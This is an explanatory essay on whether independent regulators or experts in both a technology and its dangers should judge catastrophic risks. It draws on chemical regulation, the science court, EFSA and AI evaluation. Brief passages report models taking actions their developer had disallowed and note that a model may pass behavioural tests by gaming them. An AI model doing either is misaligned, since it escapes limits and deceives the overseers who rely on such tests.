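# Separate regulators or experts in both fields: who should judge the risks of a new technology

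## Who should judge the risks of a new technology

When a laboratory builds a new technology that might do great harm, someone has to judge whether it is safe to continue. One long-standing view is that the judge should be independent of the builders, as a government regulator is, because builders want their work to succeed. Another is that the judge should be an expert in both the technology and the ways it could cause a catastrophe, because people without that knowledge may miss the danger. The disagreement matters most for the few technologies that could, at worst, cause human extinction, such as some kinds of biological research and advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

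In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic faced such a choice with its model Claude Mythos Preview. During training, staff saw signs that the model would be very capable, and they worried that it might damage the company's computer systems once employees used it. So, for the first time, Anthropic ran a 24-hour internal review of a model's behaviour before opening it to wide internal use. The model passed, and employees began using an early version on February 24. Testing then showed that it could find and exploit security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, including flaws unknown to the software's makers. Anthropic decided against a general release and gave the model to a small number of partners for defensive work.

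Anthropic's specialists wrote up the evidence on risk, colleagues commented on it, and a company officer made the final determination. Outside testers, including government bodies, also examined the model, and Anthropic included their findings in its assessment. The company concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, but conceded that this took judgement because the model was too capable for many of the tests with objective scores. Staff had to interpret noisy trends and gather impressions from colleagues who had used the model.

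### Makers, assessors and deciders

The maker of a technology is the person, team or company that invents, develops or promotes it. The assessor estimates how likely and how bad the technology's harms are. The decider has the authority to approve, restrict or stop it. Anthropic was all three for Mythos. A body that both makes or promotes a technology and judges its safety has a dual role. The standard historical example is the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power until 1975.

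The European Union handles food additives differently. A manufacturer makes the additive, and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses it. According to EFSA's *Risk Assessment Vs Risk Management*, the authority has no laboratories and does no new research. It collects and analyses existing studies and advises the European Commission, the European Parliament and the authorities of the member states, which make the decisions.

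That pattern depends on treating estimating a risk and deciding what to do about it as separate tasks. The classic definitions come from the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), written by a committee advising the US government on toxic chemicals. The report divides risk assessment into up to four steps. The assessor determines whether a chemical causes a given illness, how the chance of illness rises with the dose, and how much of the chemical people take in, and then describes the resulting risk and its uncertainties. Risk management means weighing policy options in light of that result and of engineering, economic, social and political concerns.

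The line between risk assessment and risk management is less clear than the definitions suggest. Assessors often have to estimate the effect of small doses from data on large ones, and they cannot tell from the data alone which mathematical model to use. The committee called such choices "risk assessment policy" and blamed some of the controversy over regulation on people confusing them with the broader choices of risk management. So even assessors who stay strictly within the science have some discretion, and a stake in the answer can influence how they use it.

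Americans and Europeans drew different lessons about how to organise the work. The European Parliament and Council, in *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002), defined risk management as a process "distinct from risk assessment", and EU law gives the two tasks to different bodies. Food Safety News' *Risk assessment vs risk management* (2014) explains that this is meant to make clear the distinction between science and politics. The National Research Council committee wanted the same distinction in every written assessment, but it advised against moving the assessors into a separate organisation. It had compared four US agencies and found no clear advantage in any one structure, though it admitted that the agencies differed too much for a firm comparison. The committee also thought a separate body would respond more slowly to regulators' needs. Above all, it thought the basic problem was how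 little was known about the hazards, and wrote that "administrative relocation will not, however, improve the knowledge base". It preferred to have independent scientists review the major assessments.

The committee's argument was about separating the people who assess risks from those who decide what to do about them. The choice between regulators and insiders is about separating assessors from the people who make the technology. The committee's reasoning still applies, because putting assessors under a new chain of command changes whom they answer to but doesn't immediately change what they know.

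### Two designs for two different problems

Separation means that different people, in different chains of command, make a technology and assess its risks. It guards against conflict of interest, which is a stake in the outcome that could bias a person's judgement, whether or not they notice. Dual expertise means that one person has working knowledge of both a technology and its possible catastrophic effects, which guards against ignorance.

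The biologist Kevin Esvelt is an example of how a maker can have expertise in both fields. He had the idea of using the gene-editing tool CRISPR to build a gene drive, a genetic element that spreads through a wild population because offspring inherit it more often than chance would allow. Crawford's *Draft for comment: Towards a philosophy of safety* quotes Esvelt recalling that he worked through the ways someone might misuse the idea before mentioning it even to George Church, the geneticist he mostly worked with. Crawford argues more generally that scientists and engineers are closest to the risks of what they build and will be the first able to spot them. No regulator could have assessed the potential for misuse at that moment, because none had heard of the idea, but nobody outside could have checked Esvelt's assessment either.

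Separation concerns whom the assessor answers to, and dual expertise concerns what the assessor knows, so an assessor can have either, both or neither. People often argue as though the two were rival answers to one question.

| | Answers to the maker, or is the maker | Does not answer to the maker |
|---|---|---|
| **Has expertise in both the technology and its catastrophic effects** | Esvelt, thinking through the misuse of his own gene drive | A government team of AI and weapons specialists testing a company's model |
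| **Lacks expertise in one or both** | A software team with no training in failure analysis, checking its own program | Legislators judging the dangers of AI while still learning how audits can go wrong |

The example of the software team comes from a comment on Crawford's draft, in which a reader complains that programmers lack the training in risk assessment and failure modes that civil and mechanical engineers receive. The example of the legislators is based on real ones. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes lawmakers who are still learning the pitfalls of AI audits as California and dozens of countries seek to make them mandatory. The government bodies that tested Mythos count as independent experts to the extent that their staff knew both fields. However, Anthropic gave them the model, so assessors who don't take orders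 from a maker can still depend on it for access to the technology.

If many independent people had both kinds of knowledge, there would be little to argue about. But much of what a maker knows is tacit knowledge, know-how that people gain by practice and cannot fully write down, and people usually get it by working for a maker. Where independent experts are scarce, a government has to choose between insiders, who understand the danger but have a reason to play it down, and outsiders, who have no such reason but may not understand the danger. The rest of the dispute is largely about which choice is worse and whether some arrangement can avoid having to choose.

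Both properties also come in degrees. Money, careers or a shared outlook can gradually lead a regulator that is independent by statute to serve the industry it oversees, which political scientists call regulatory capture. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that outside evaluators of AI models attract doubts on both counts. An assessor who is independent of the maker can still have other allegiances. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some of these evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk.

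### Why accidents cannot teach about extinction

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. These risks make it harder to choose an assessor because people have learned much of what they know about safety by studying accidents, and they cannot rely on that method with existential risks.

The forum post *Safety regulators* (2020) uses electricity to illustrate the usual sequence. At first people could produce only occasional sparks. Later they brought current into homes, where it sometimes caused fires or electrocuted someone. Insulation and fuses then removed most of that harm. A reader replied that the harm in the middle stage normally drives the improvement, because it gives people an incentive to be safe and the worst problems get attention first, but was unsure that this works for rarer and more severe risks. Crawford likewise describes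 much of the history of safety as reactive, and gives the example of X-rays, whose danger nobody guessed at first because people could neither see nor feel them.

A commenter on Crawford's draft cites the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who defended learning from error in *Searching for Safety*. Wildavsky argued that a society that insists on knowing the result of every trial in advance will try very little, and will keep suffering from old hazards that new technology could have reduced. Crawford largely accepts this argument, except for existential risk, where "there is literally no way to learn or recover from mistakes".

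A clean record is weak evidence that a technology is safe. Suppose that each use carries the same independent chance *p* of disaster. The chance of *n* safe uses in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 3 per cent, 100 uses would still pass without incident about one time in twenty, so 100 safe uses cannot confidently rule out a risk that high. Ruling out a risk of one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million safe uses. This hardly matters for ordinary hazards, because failures do occur and engineers can study them. But extinction would leave nobody to record it, so the count of past extinctions is always zero, however high the risk was.

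Near misses can provide some evidence about severe failures. *Social Control of Technological Risks* (Parson, 2016) points out that nuclear power and civil aviation have a long record of small failures, which improve knowledge of the severe ones. Small failures are informative only if they share a cause with a severe failure. Anthropic saw rare instances of its models taking actions the company had clearly disallowed and treated these as warning signs, but experts would still have to judge how much they reveal about a far more capable system.

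Some possible disasters have no smaller version to study. Parson discusses three cases in which scientists raised the possibility that research itself might cause an extreme catastrophe: the first recombinant DNA experiments of the early 1970s, later work to make lethal influenza viruses spread between mammals, and particle colliders at Brookhaven and near Geneva. Each time, relevant experts disagreed about whether the danger deserved serious study, and analogies with familiar processes gave only very weak upper limits on its probability. The DNA and collider research went ahead after expert review, and nothing terrible happened. Parson allows that the reviews may have been sound, but also that they may have been closer to ritual and humanity simply lucky, and the outcome doesn't show which.

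Anyone assessing an existential risk has to do so before it happens, using theory and whatever partial tests are available. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) finds no settled way to measure the risk that people lose control of AI, and notes that a model may score well on a behavioural test only because training taught it to game the test. Crawford warns that prediction from theory also has limits, and that beyond them it becomes prophecy.

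The lack of accident statistics for extinction risks strengthens the case for separate regulators and for experts in both fields. An outsider can use accident statistics to judge an ordinary machine without understanding every part of it. Without them, the judgment depends almost entirely on understanding the technology, so an outsider's ignorance matters more. A maker's bias also matters more, because accidents expose over-optimistic estimates of ordinary risks, while an over-optimistic estimate of an extinction risk may never be corrected in time.

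### The dilemma of knowledge and control

Timing is another difficulty. The British scholar David Collingridge argued in 1980 that when a technology is new, society can still control it but cannot know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time those consequences are apparent, he wrote in a passage quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, "control has become costly and slow". People have by then invested in the technology and arranged their lives around it. In Fronteras Desk's *ASU Experts Weigh The Risks Of Innovation*, Daniel Sarewitz of Arizona State University gives the example of the car: in 1910 nobody knew what combustion engines would do to the climate, and now that people know, no one can tell a billion drivers to stop.

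The dilemma is a tendency with many exceptions. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, trace it to assumptions about timing, knowledge and the power to act, and question all of them. Parson finds that control has worked well where a new technology does harm in a familiar way, such as through a known pollutant, and where builders can put several layers of protection into a small number of well-run facilities. It has worked worst where scientists discover a new mechanism of harm after a product is already in wide use, as with the chemicals that deplete the ozone layer. He also reports an argument by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters that in fisheries, political pressure leads people to resolve each uncertainty about the stock in favour of catching more. There the stakes distort people's knowledge of the stock well before anyone considers control.

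The dilemma affects who should judge the risks because both knowledge and interests change as a technology matures. At first, little is known about the technology, mostly by its makers, and few others have much to gain or lose. Later, outsiders can learn from experience, and by then the makers have customers and investors to protect. For most technologies, a society can therefore rely initially on the makers' judgement and build up an independent regulator as evidence comes in. This may not work for an extinction risk, because the evidence a regulator would learn from could be the catastrophe itself.

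Genus and Stirling recount that Collingridge's own answer was to keep options open and decisions correctable, for instance by preferring many small units to a few very large ones. No one can correct an extinction, but the steps that lead up to it may still be reversible. Anthropic's release of Mythos to a few partners was a reversible step, because a company can widen access later more easily than it can undo the harm from opening it too soon. Someone still has to recognise the last reversible step before anyone takes it, which also requires judging a technology that few people outside the laboratory understand.

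## The case for separate assessors

The first argument for separate assessors is that people who think a technology is too dangerous to build seldom take jobs building it. Suppose that equally able scientists honestly estimate the chance that a project ends in disaster. Their estimates scatter around the true value of 5 per cent, and only those who put the chance below 3 per cent are willing to join. Everyone in the laboratory will then underestimate the risk, though none of them has been careless or dishonest. Discussing the risk with colleagues will not correct the error much, because the scientists with higher estimates work elsewhere.

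Approval also brings makers money, reputation and the chance to finish work they may have spent years on, while most of any harm will fall on other people. Makers may not notice how this influences their judgment, and psychologists have run experiments to find out how strong the influence is.

Even a maker who judges its own technology without bias has trouble being believed. A laboratory that searched hard for dangers and found none will publish much the same favourable report as one that avoided looking. Readers who cannot repeat the work cannot tell the two apart, so they have reason to discount both. An honest maker therefore benefits from a separate assessor too, because a favourable verdict is more credible when it comes from someone with nothing to gain from it. The National Research Council's committee on toxic chemicals had a similar worry about regulators. In a passage that Shrader-Frechette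 (1995) quotes, it warned that an assessment can lose credibility if people see risk-management concerns affecting it.

Self-selection can also work in the other direction. People who spend their careers studying a danger probably think it is serious, and their funding may depend on others agreeing. An assessor with no ties to the makers may therefore still have a stake in raising the alarm. Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who had founded and run an industrial research laboratory, complained in *The Separation of Facts and Values* (1995) that witnesses who come to Washington to report a problem and ask for money to deal with it always vastly outnumber those who cast doubt on it. He had by then spent almost thirty years promoting a way to deal with experts who have a stake, whichever side they are on.

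### The science court

Kantrowitz first set out the idea in the journal *Science* in 1967, calling it an "institution for scientific judgment". *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010) traces its history. Governments faced what Kantrowitz called mixed decisions, which depended partly on new science and partly on moral and political choices, and often had to act before scientists agreed. They usually turned to advisory committees, which Kantrowitz distrusted because members often arrived with fixed ideas and did not have to account for their advice in public.

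Arthur Kantrowitz proposed three rules. Scientists should settle the factual questions apart from the moral and political ones. The people who judge the evidence should not also argue for a position. And the judges should publish their findings, so that others can use them and hold the judges to account. In 1975 he added a courtroom procedure, in which advocates for each side would cross-examine each other before a permanent group of judges.

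The sociologist Allan Mazur, who was studying disputes over nuclear power, had meanwhile arrived at nearly the same plan. In the version he recalls in *The Science Court* (Mazur, 1993), the judges would have no say over policy. They might decide whether a given amount of radiation would cause a given number of cancers, but they would have no special wisdom about how many cancers a society should accept in return for electricity.

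In 1976 President Gerald Ford's administration set up a task force to plan a trial run of the institution. Kantrowitz chaired it, and Mazur was a member. Journalists had begun to call the institution a "science court", a name both men came to regret. Researchers in the disputed field would understand the evidence best, but many would already have taken sides. The task force therefore wanted the judges to be "established experts in areas adjacent to the dispute" (quoted in Field 2000, *Pursuing Transparency through Science Courts*), and it ruled out anyone who worked on the disputed question or had a bias about it. A referee would keep order. The judges' report would list the facts that both sides accepted, rule on the disputed ones where the evidence allowed, and suggest research on the rest.

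Choosing judges from neighbouring scientific fields was a compromise between knowledge and independence. These judges would know how to weigh evidence in general and would rely on the advocates for the details. The critic Richard Talbott doubted that the compromise was possible, because anyone competent to follow the technical issues would probably already have firm views on them. Cross-examination was supposed to make up for what the judges did not know, since each advocate had a motive to point out whatever the other side left out. But this requires able advocates on both sides, and the sceptics may not find one when a technology is so new that nearly everyone who understands it works for its makers.

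Other critics called the plan naive. The physicist Barry Casper argued that facts and values could not be separated, because deciding which factual questions matter is already a political choice. Several thought that a procedure borrowed from the law would reward winning over finding the truth. Jurs recounts that a different group found the plan authoritarian. They feared that the public would take the judges' findings as final, that the qualifications would get lost, and that scientists with minority views would lose their funding. Some brought up Galileo's trial and Orwell's *1984*. The task force had tried to prevent such objections by writing that "we have no illusions that this procedure will arrive at the truth".

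For a few months, an experiment with the science court looked likely. About 250 people attended a meeting on the idea in Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1976. The anthropologist Margaret Mead, its best-known critic, came and ended up endorsing an experiment, as did the leaders of 28 scientific organisations. Both candidates for president supported the principle. Then Jimmy Carter replaced Ford, and the new administration had other priorities. Kantrowitz blamed politicians' unwillingness to help create an institution they might be unable to control. The science court came closest to a full test in Minnesota, where the governor suggested using one in a dispute over a high-voltage power line. A mediator negotiated with the utilities and their opponents, but they never agreed on terms, and the idea had failed by the spring of 1978.

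Some smaller trials did take place at universities. At Syracuse, Mazur refereed between scientists who disagreed about whether the fields around power lines damage health. The scientists had testified at the same hearings but had hardly communicated in three years. Mazur passed a list of factual claims from one side to the other and back, and after one revision both sides had a usable statement of their disagreement. Kantrowitz ran similar hearings at Berkeley and Dartmouth on the chemicals that leaked at Love Canal, in New York State, and on the feasibility of the "Star Wars" missile defence system.

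Mazur concluded that separating facts from policy was easy in practice, despite the philosophical objections. He also found that the disputes remaining at the end were always about missing data, which no judge could supply, so he would now leave out the judges and keep only the referee. University seminars are an easy test of the first conclusion, because nobody's product or power line depended on the result. The second seems more secure, and it agrees with the National Research Council committee's finding that, for chemicals, ignorance was a bigger problem than organisation.

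Mazur also noticed that the side losing the policy fight always wanted to take part, while the winning side had to be urged. A company whose product is on its way to approval has little to gain from independent judges and something to lose. If this pattern holds more widely, makers will volunteer for outside assessment mainly when they are losing, and a government that wants it in other cases will have to require it.

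The closest official equivalent was a public board of inquiry at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA had used the procedure only once when the National Academies published *Organizational Arrangements for Risk Assessment*, a chapter of their 1983 report on toxic chemicals. Three independent scientists heard a dispute over the safety of the sweetener aspartame. The process took more than a year, and the parties argued at length about who should sit on the board and whether its members were objective. The board concluded that the FDA should not approve aspartame, but the agency's commissioner overruled it. The argument about bias had shifted to the choice of judges, and their independence gave them no power over the decision.

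### Four models in the Red Book

Calls for separation continued after the science court. In 1978 the White House science office recommended that US agencies separate the assessment of cancer risks from the choice of regulations. The American Industrial Health Council, an industry body, wanted a central panel of 15 part-time scientists whose findings would stand unless someone rebutted them. A bill in Congress went further and proposed a full-time council whose findings would bind the agencies. Critics behind these plans suspected regulators of overstating risks they wanted to regulate and understating those they did not. In this case, manufacturers were among those asking for independent assessors, as protection against officials.

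Congress asked for a study, and the National Research Council gave it to a committee of 14 that included a health specialist from the car workers' union and an employee of a chemical company. The committee's 1983 report, which specialists call the Red Book, compared four ways of organising risk assessment. Its main examples were the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets limits on hazards in American workplaces; the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a research body that advises OSHA; the FDA; and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

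| Model | Who assesses the risk | An example | What the committee observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration | The unit that also drafts the regulations | OSHA's directorate for health standards | Some of the same staff did both jobs |
| Separation within an agency | A different office of the same agency | EPA's Carcinogen Assessment Group | The group escaped daily pressure from the regulatory offices, but one of them did its own assessments |
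| Separation outside the agency | Another organisation | NIOSH, advising OSHA | Few of its recommendations became regulations |
| Scientific review panels | Agency staff, with outside scientists checking their work | EPA's panel on pesticides | The panel usually agreed with the agency and made its decisions more credible |

OSHA had tried to separate the two jobs for substances that cause cancer. One office was supposed to assess the risk and another to draft the standard, but OSHA had too few people, so individual staff members did both. Separation needs two sets of competent people, so a small agency can have separate offices on its organisation chart without separating the work in practice.

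Unlike OSHA's own offices, NIOSH was separate from the regulator. Congress created both agencies in 1970 but put them in different government departments. NIOSH reviewed the science on a hazard and recommended a standard, and Congress expected OSHA to follow closely. But NIOSH chose its subjects with little input from OSHA, and its documents had little to do with what OSHA was working on. By 1982 it had sent OSHA dozens of them, on subjects from acetylene to zinc oxide, and relatively few had led to a standard. In ten years OSHA completed permanent health standards for only 23 substances or processes, 14 of them in a single rule.

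OSHA gradually relied less on NIOSH. At first it had only a handful of health scientists and needed NIOSH's evaluations. Then it hired more, and a court told it to review for itself all the studies behind a proposed standard. From 1976 the two bodies were largely duplicating each other's work. The committee could not establish that the separation had kept economic considerations out of the science, which was its purpose. NIOSH had no written guidelines for assessing risks, so outsiders could not easily tell its scientific judgements from its policy judgements.

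EPA's Carcinogen Assessment Group was closer to the people who used its work. It had 11 full-time professionals, nine of them with doctorates, and had assessed about 150 chemicals since 1976. It had changed its guidelines without publishing a full current version, so outside reviewers criticised its conclusions without knowing what rules it had followed. The reviewers thought some disputes were about science, but the agency's staff regarded them as matters of policy, such as how cautious to be when the evidence was unclear.

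The National Academies committee was most impressed by the panels that reviewed an agency's work. EPA's pesticide panel had seven members, chosen by the head of the agency from lists drawn up by two outside scientific bodies, and it met in public. The panel mostly agreed with EPA's science, although some of the agency's critics had expected it to reject it. The committee judged that this agreement had helped EPA with both environmental groups and industry, and had made its decisions harder to challenge in court. This supports the argument about credibility better than a string of reversals would have, because EPA's assessments may have been sound all along, but people believed them more readily after someone else had checked them.

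In the FDA's similar review of non-prescription drugs, seventeen outside panels met 522 times over nine years and judged the safety and effectiveness of 722 ingredients. Manufacturers could submit evidence and argue their case. They almost always accepted the panels' judgements on safety, and none managed to overturn a finding that the FDA had endorsed. The committee attributed this partly to the open process and its long, documented reports. It also noted that the panels had seldom threatened a major product, and it expected more resistance if they did.

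### What the committee recommended

The committee accepted that separation might help to keep the concerns of risk management out of an assessment. Those concerns had intruded in 1979, when the FDA made public a plan to act against nitrite, a food preservative, before its own scientists had been able to evaluate the key data. But the committee could not say how much separation was best, and it found that the drawbacks grew as separation increased. Assessors and regulators need to talk to each other so that regulators interpret the estimates properly and assessors look at the options under consideration. When the two work in different organisations, their schedules can diverge, as happened with NIOSH and OSHA.

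The National Academies committee also thought that separation would not achieve its supporters' main aim, which was to separate science from policy. The opening chapter of its report, *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, explains why. The largest animal study on record had used 24,000 animals, yet it was designed only to find the dose that raised the rate of tumours by one percentage point. Regulators often cared about much smaller risks, between one in a thousand and one in a hundred thousand. Models that fitted the data about equally well gave very different answers for risks that small, so an assessor in any organisation would have to make a policy choice between them. If a separate body made such choices, the committee argued, it too would have to become politically accountable.

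So the committee left the agencies' structure largely alone and recommended independent review, along with written guidelines and full written assessments that explain each such choice. It wanted the reviewers to sit on standing panels, because temporary ones spent much of their time working out what their job was. Members should be chosen more for their scientific competence than to balance industry, unions and other interests. The panels should see an assessment before the agency announces what it intends to do, because officials have in effect made up their minds by the time of the announcement. The agency should not have to follow the panels' advice, but it should have to show that it considered the advice. The panels should also be able to examine decisions not to regulate, which an agency could otherwise keep from them.

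The National Academies committee's finding that no structure was clearly better is weak evidence that structure does not matter. The committee admitted that it had little data and no accepted standard for judging the agencies, and that it relied heavily on its members' experience. Nearly all its cases were about chemicals that might cause cancer, a slow and familiar kind of harm. The account of NIOSH is more informative because it shows how a separate assessor can lose its influence without anyone deciding to take it away.

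### The European Union after mad cow disease

The committee chose not to study other countries because it considered their political institutions too different for the lessons to carry over. Nearly twenty years later, the European Union adopted the design the committee had declined to recommend. The crisis over bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, prompted the change. British ministers had assured the public for years that beef was safe, but in March 1996 they announced that the disease had probably spread to people, in whom it causes a fatal brain illness. The British ministry in charge of food safety was also responsible for supporting farmers and the food industry, which made its earlier assurances look worse. A European Parliament inquiry accused the European Commission of having put the beef market ahead of public health.

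The Commission responded by moving its scientific committees into the department for consumer policy, away from the departments for farming and industry. In 2000 it proposed an independent food authority, and the EU's general food law of 2002 created EFSA, with no power to regulate. The Commission argued that giving such power to an independent body would weaken democratic accountability. American opponents of separation had also appealed to accountability, arguing that officials who must answer for a decision should be responsible for all of it, including the assessment behind it.

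Since then, critics have complained less about political interference in EFSA than about its closeness to industry. In 2012 the European Court of Auditors examined how four EU agencies, including EFSA, handled conflicts of interest and concluded that none did so adequately. Campaign groups have repeatedly objected to the number of experts on EFSA's panels who have links to food companies. EFSA has tightened its rules but warned that excluding everyone who has ever worked with industry would leave it short of people who know the subject.

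Manufacturers also supply much of the evidence on their products' risks. In 2015 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that the weedkiller glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in people, a few months after the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classed it as probably carcinogenic. Part of the dispute was over unpublished company studies that EFSA had used but outside scientists could not fully examine. Under a 2019 law, EFSA now publishes the studies that companies submit, apart from confidential details. Such disputes show that an assessor can be well protected from decision-makers and still depend on manufacturers, though they don't show that EFSA's assessments are worse than those of an agency that also made the decisions.

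### Separate from deciders or separate from makers

The Red Book and the European reform both concerned the distinction between assessors and deciders. Kantrowitz's first rule, separating facts from values, matches that distinction too. His second rule, that advocates should not be judges, is closer to the distinction between assessors and makers, because a maker is usually the strongest advocate of its own technology.

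A government can separate risk assessors from industry interests without separating them from the officials who manage the risks, or the reverse. Britain responded to BSE by creating the Food Standards Agency, which opened in 2000. This took food safety away from the ministry that supported farming but kept risk assessment and risk management in one organisation. The EU put assessment and management in different organisations, but its assessors still used company data. American law provided for both kinds of separation. From 1981 the Consumer Product Safety Commission had to consult seven outside scientists before it made rules about products that might cause cancer, birth defects or genetic mutations. None of them could be a government employee or have financial ties to any company that made or sold consumer products.

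The two kinds of separation also differ in how many experts they leave available. OSHA could manage without NIOSH because toxicologists also worked in universities, hospitals and other agencies, and OSHA could hire some. If only a few laboratories have a new technology, a government that rules out everyone with ties to its makers may have nobody left to hire.

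## The case for experts in both the technology and its dangers

Advocates of dual expertise point out that a technology's makers can see a hazard before anyone else, as Esvelt did with gene drives, and can also change the design. Esvelt's group later proposed "daisy drives", which stop spreading after some generations because they run out of a necessary component. A regulator who recognised the danger might have banned the original drive or limited its use, but probably would not have invented a safer one.

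Changes that make a technology safer are easiest at the start. A scientist who sees a danger in a sketch can draw a different one, but finding the same danger ten years later may mean closing factories. Under Collingridge's dilemma, control is easy only for a short period, when the makers are often the only people who know there is anything to control.

Makers also know things they cannot write down. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. None succeeded using written sources alone, and those that did succeed had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. The scientists who failed were specialists with every reason to read the papers carefully, and a regulator who receives a maker's design documents and test results is usually in a worse position than they were. However, judging a laser may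 take less knowledge than building one. If it takes much less, the case for insiders is much weaker.

### Judging the builders instead of the machine

In *Watching the Watchmaker* (2009), the sociologist John Downer argues that regulators of complex technology cannot assess the machine itself. His example is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves new airliner designs. In one of its tests, engineers run an engine at high speed and fire birds into it from a cannon. The birds have to hit the engine where it is most vulnerable, which depends on the design of the fan blades and on the weight and speed of the bird. The FAA chose a speed of 200 knots, although airliners may fly at up to 250 at low altitude. It argued that the lower speed is harsher because the blade is likely to take the impact of a heavier slice of bird, but a pilots' association doubted this. Settling even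 the bird speed for this one engine test takes materials scientists, statisticians and ornithologists, all making judgements from limited evidence.

Downer reports that people in the industry widely accept that an aircraft could pass every test and still be unsafe. Someone therefore has to judge what the results mean. That takes long practice with that kind of machine, which the FAA's staff lack, so the agency authorises the manufacturers' engineers to do most of the checking on its behalf. An internal review in 1989 found that the FAA had handed over nearly all the certification work on the flight management system of Boeing's 747-400 because its own staff did not know the system well enough to contribute.

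The agency's officials may be unable to check a calculation about a turbine blade, but they can still find out whether the engineer who did it is competent and honest. They learn much of this from gossip, since engineers know which of their colleagues are careful. Downer calls this practice of judging people "second-order" regulation and finds it in other industries too. A regulator at Britain's Ministry of Defence described companies in which some teams could do safety-critical work while others could not even program a fruit machine.

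Downer thinks the FAA would be badly placed to judge the machines even with unlimited money, but the evidence does not quite establish that, because the agency never had the money. In the 1990s it identified 23 specialities in which it needed its own experts, but authorised only 11 posts and filled eight. Judging people by reputation is also easier in aviation than it would be for an untried technology. Decades of flights and crashes have given engineers some idea of whom to trust, but nobody can have earned a similar reputation for predicting a catastrophe that has never happened.

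In a mature industry, knowledge can also spread beyond the makers. Le Coze and Journé write in *The Regulator–Regulatee Relationship in High-Hazard Industry Sectors* that French inspectors of hazardous plants once concentrated on details such as the thickness of vessels. They now rely more on a "safety case", a document in which the company explains how it controls its hazards. Most companies hire consultants to write it, so many people outside the companies must understand such plants. Inspectors can also demand that another expert review the safety case, but the company chooses and pays that expert, who therefore still has a reason to please it.

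### How much an outsider can learn

A regulator could hire more specialists, but this would help only if people can understand a technology without building it. Collins and his colleague Robert Evans think they can. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) distinguishes contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, fluency in the field's language without that ability. People acquire interactional expertise by talking with practitioners at length. They pick up tacit knowledge as they do so, because talking competently about a practice is itself a skill that nobody can fully write down. The strongest form of the claim is that no test using language alone could tell such a person from a practitioner. Collins and Evans call this a bold conjecture that may be wrong.

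Collins also tested the idea on himself. From the mid-1990s he spent about ten years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space and time. He could not do their calculations or help build their instruments. *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes how a gravitational-wave physicist put seven technical questions to Collins and to another physicist in the field. Nine more gravitational-wave physicists then read both sets of answers with the names removed, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven could not tell which was which, and the other two picked Collins as the real physicist.

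This was a small test of one unusually dedicated outsider. In 2015 Collins took a second test, with eight new questions and a larger comparison group. The markers gave each answer up to four points, for a maximum of 32.

| Who answered | Score from gravitational-wave physicists | Score from social scientists with no background in the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
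| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department | 19 | 17 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 |

The astronomers and astrophysicists had attended seminars on gravitational waves and worked down the corridor from the specialists, but they did little better than the social scientists. This counts against the science court, which was to take its judges from neighbouring fields. The markers with no background in the subject gave everyone about the same score. A minister or legislator choosing an expert may likewise be unable to tell those who understand the subject from those who only sound as if they do.

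By 2015 Collins was attending only about one meeting a year, and his knowledge had begun to fade. He thought the physicists were wrong about why a detector might go underground, because he had missed a change in their views during the previous decade. He could fill gaps like this with a short conversation, but it was harder to keep up with whom to believe. When physicists began discussing a possible detection that September, he saved emails from 45 people in the first two days and roughly knew only 20 of them. He estimates that he would have known about 40 a few years earlier.

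An outside assessor needs constant contact with the people who build the technology, and that contact may weaken the assessor's independence. Collins, a sociologist, writes of the physicists he studied that "I got to like them and like their project". This did no harm in his work, but a regulator who felt the same way could be starting to adopt the outlook of the people being regulated, which is a form of regulatory capture.

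It is also unclear whether fluency helps people find dangers the makers have missed. In 2000 Collins argued with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO gravitational-wave project, about whether Barish's team understood the noise in their instruments well enough to build detectors costing $100 million. Much of an assessor's job is to question makers about what they do not know, and Collins could do that. But he based his case on the arguments of a disaffected scientist from the project, as Collins and Evans recount. People who learn a field by listening to its members will learn the doubts those members express, but may have more trouble noticing dangers that nobody has mentioned.

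Government agencies can learn too. *Regulatory Capacity* (2026), a study from George Washington University, examined how US regulators kept up with gene therapy and self-driving vehicles. It found that they obtained expertise in several ways, including "seeding", in which an agency uses its own resources to improve the knowledge of people outside it. The gene therapy regulators had an advantage because companies need permission from the Food and Drug Administration before they can begin trials in people, whereas responsibility for self-driving vehicles was divided among many federal, state and local bodies. A regulator probably learns faster when companies must explain their technology before they can proceed.

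### The pause on recombinant DNA

Supporters of self-governance by scientists often cite the events that led to a 1975 conference at Asilomar, in California, which Sundaram (2023) describes in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*. In the early 1970s, Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University showed that scientists could join pieces of DNA from different sources into what they called recombinant DNA. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer then showed that bacteria would copy such DNA. Colleagues who heard about the work at a meeting in 1973 arranged a public letter asking the US national academies to consider its possible hazards. In 1974 Berg and others called on scientists to put off certain experiments until they could hold a conference, and as far as anyone can tell, everyone complied.

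Participants in the three-day conference outlined a set of rules. Scientists would match the containment in a laboratory to the estimated risk of each experiment. They would develop safer "hosts" (the organisms that receive the new DNA) and "vectors" (the molecules that carry it in), and would continue to defer the most worrying experiments, such as those using DNA from dangerous pathogens. These recommendations became the basis for much of the regulation of the field in the United States and elsewhere.

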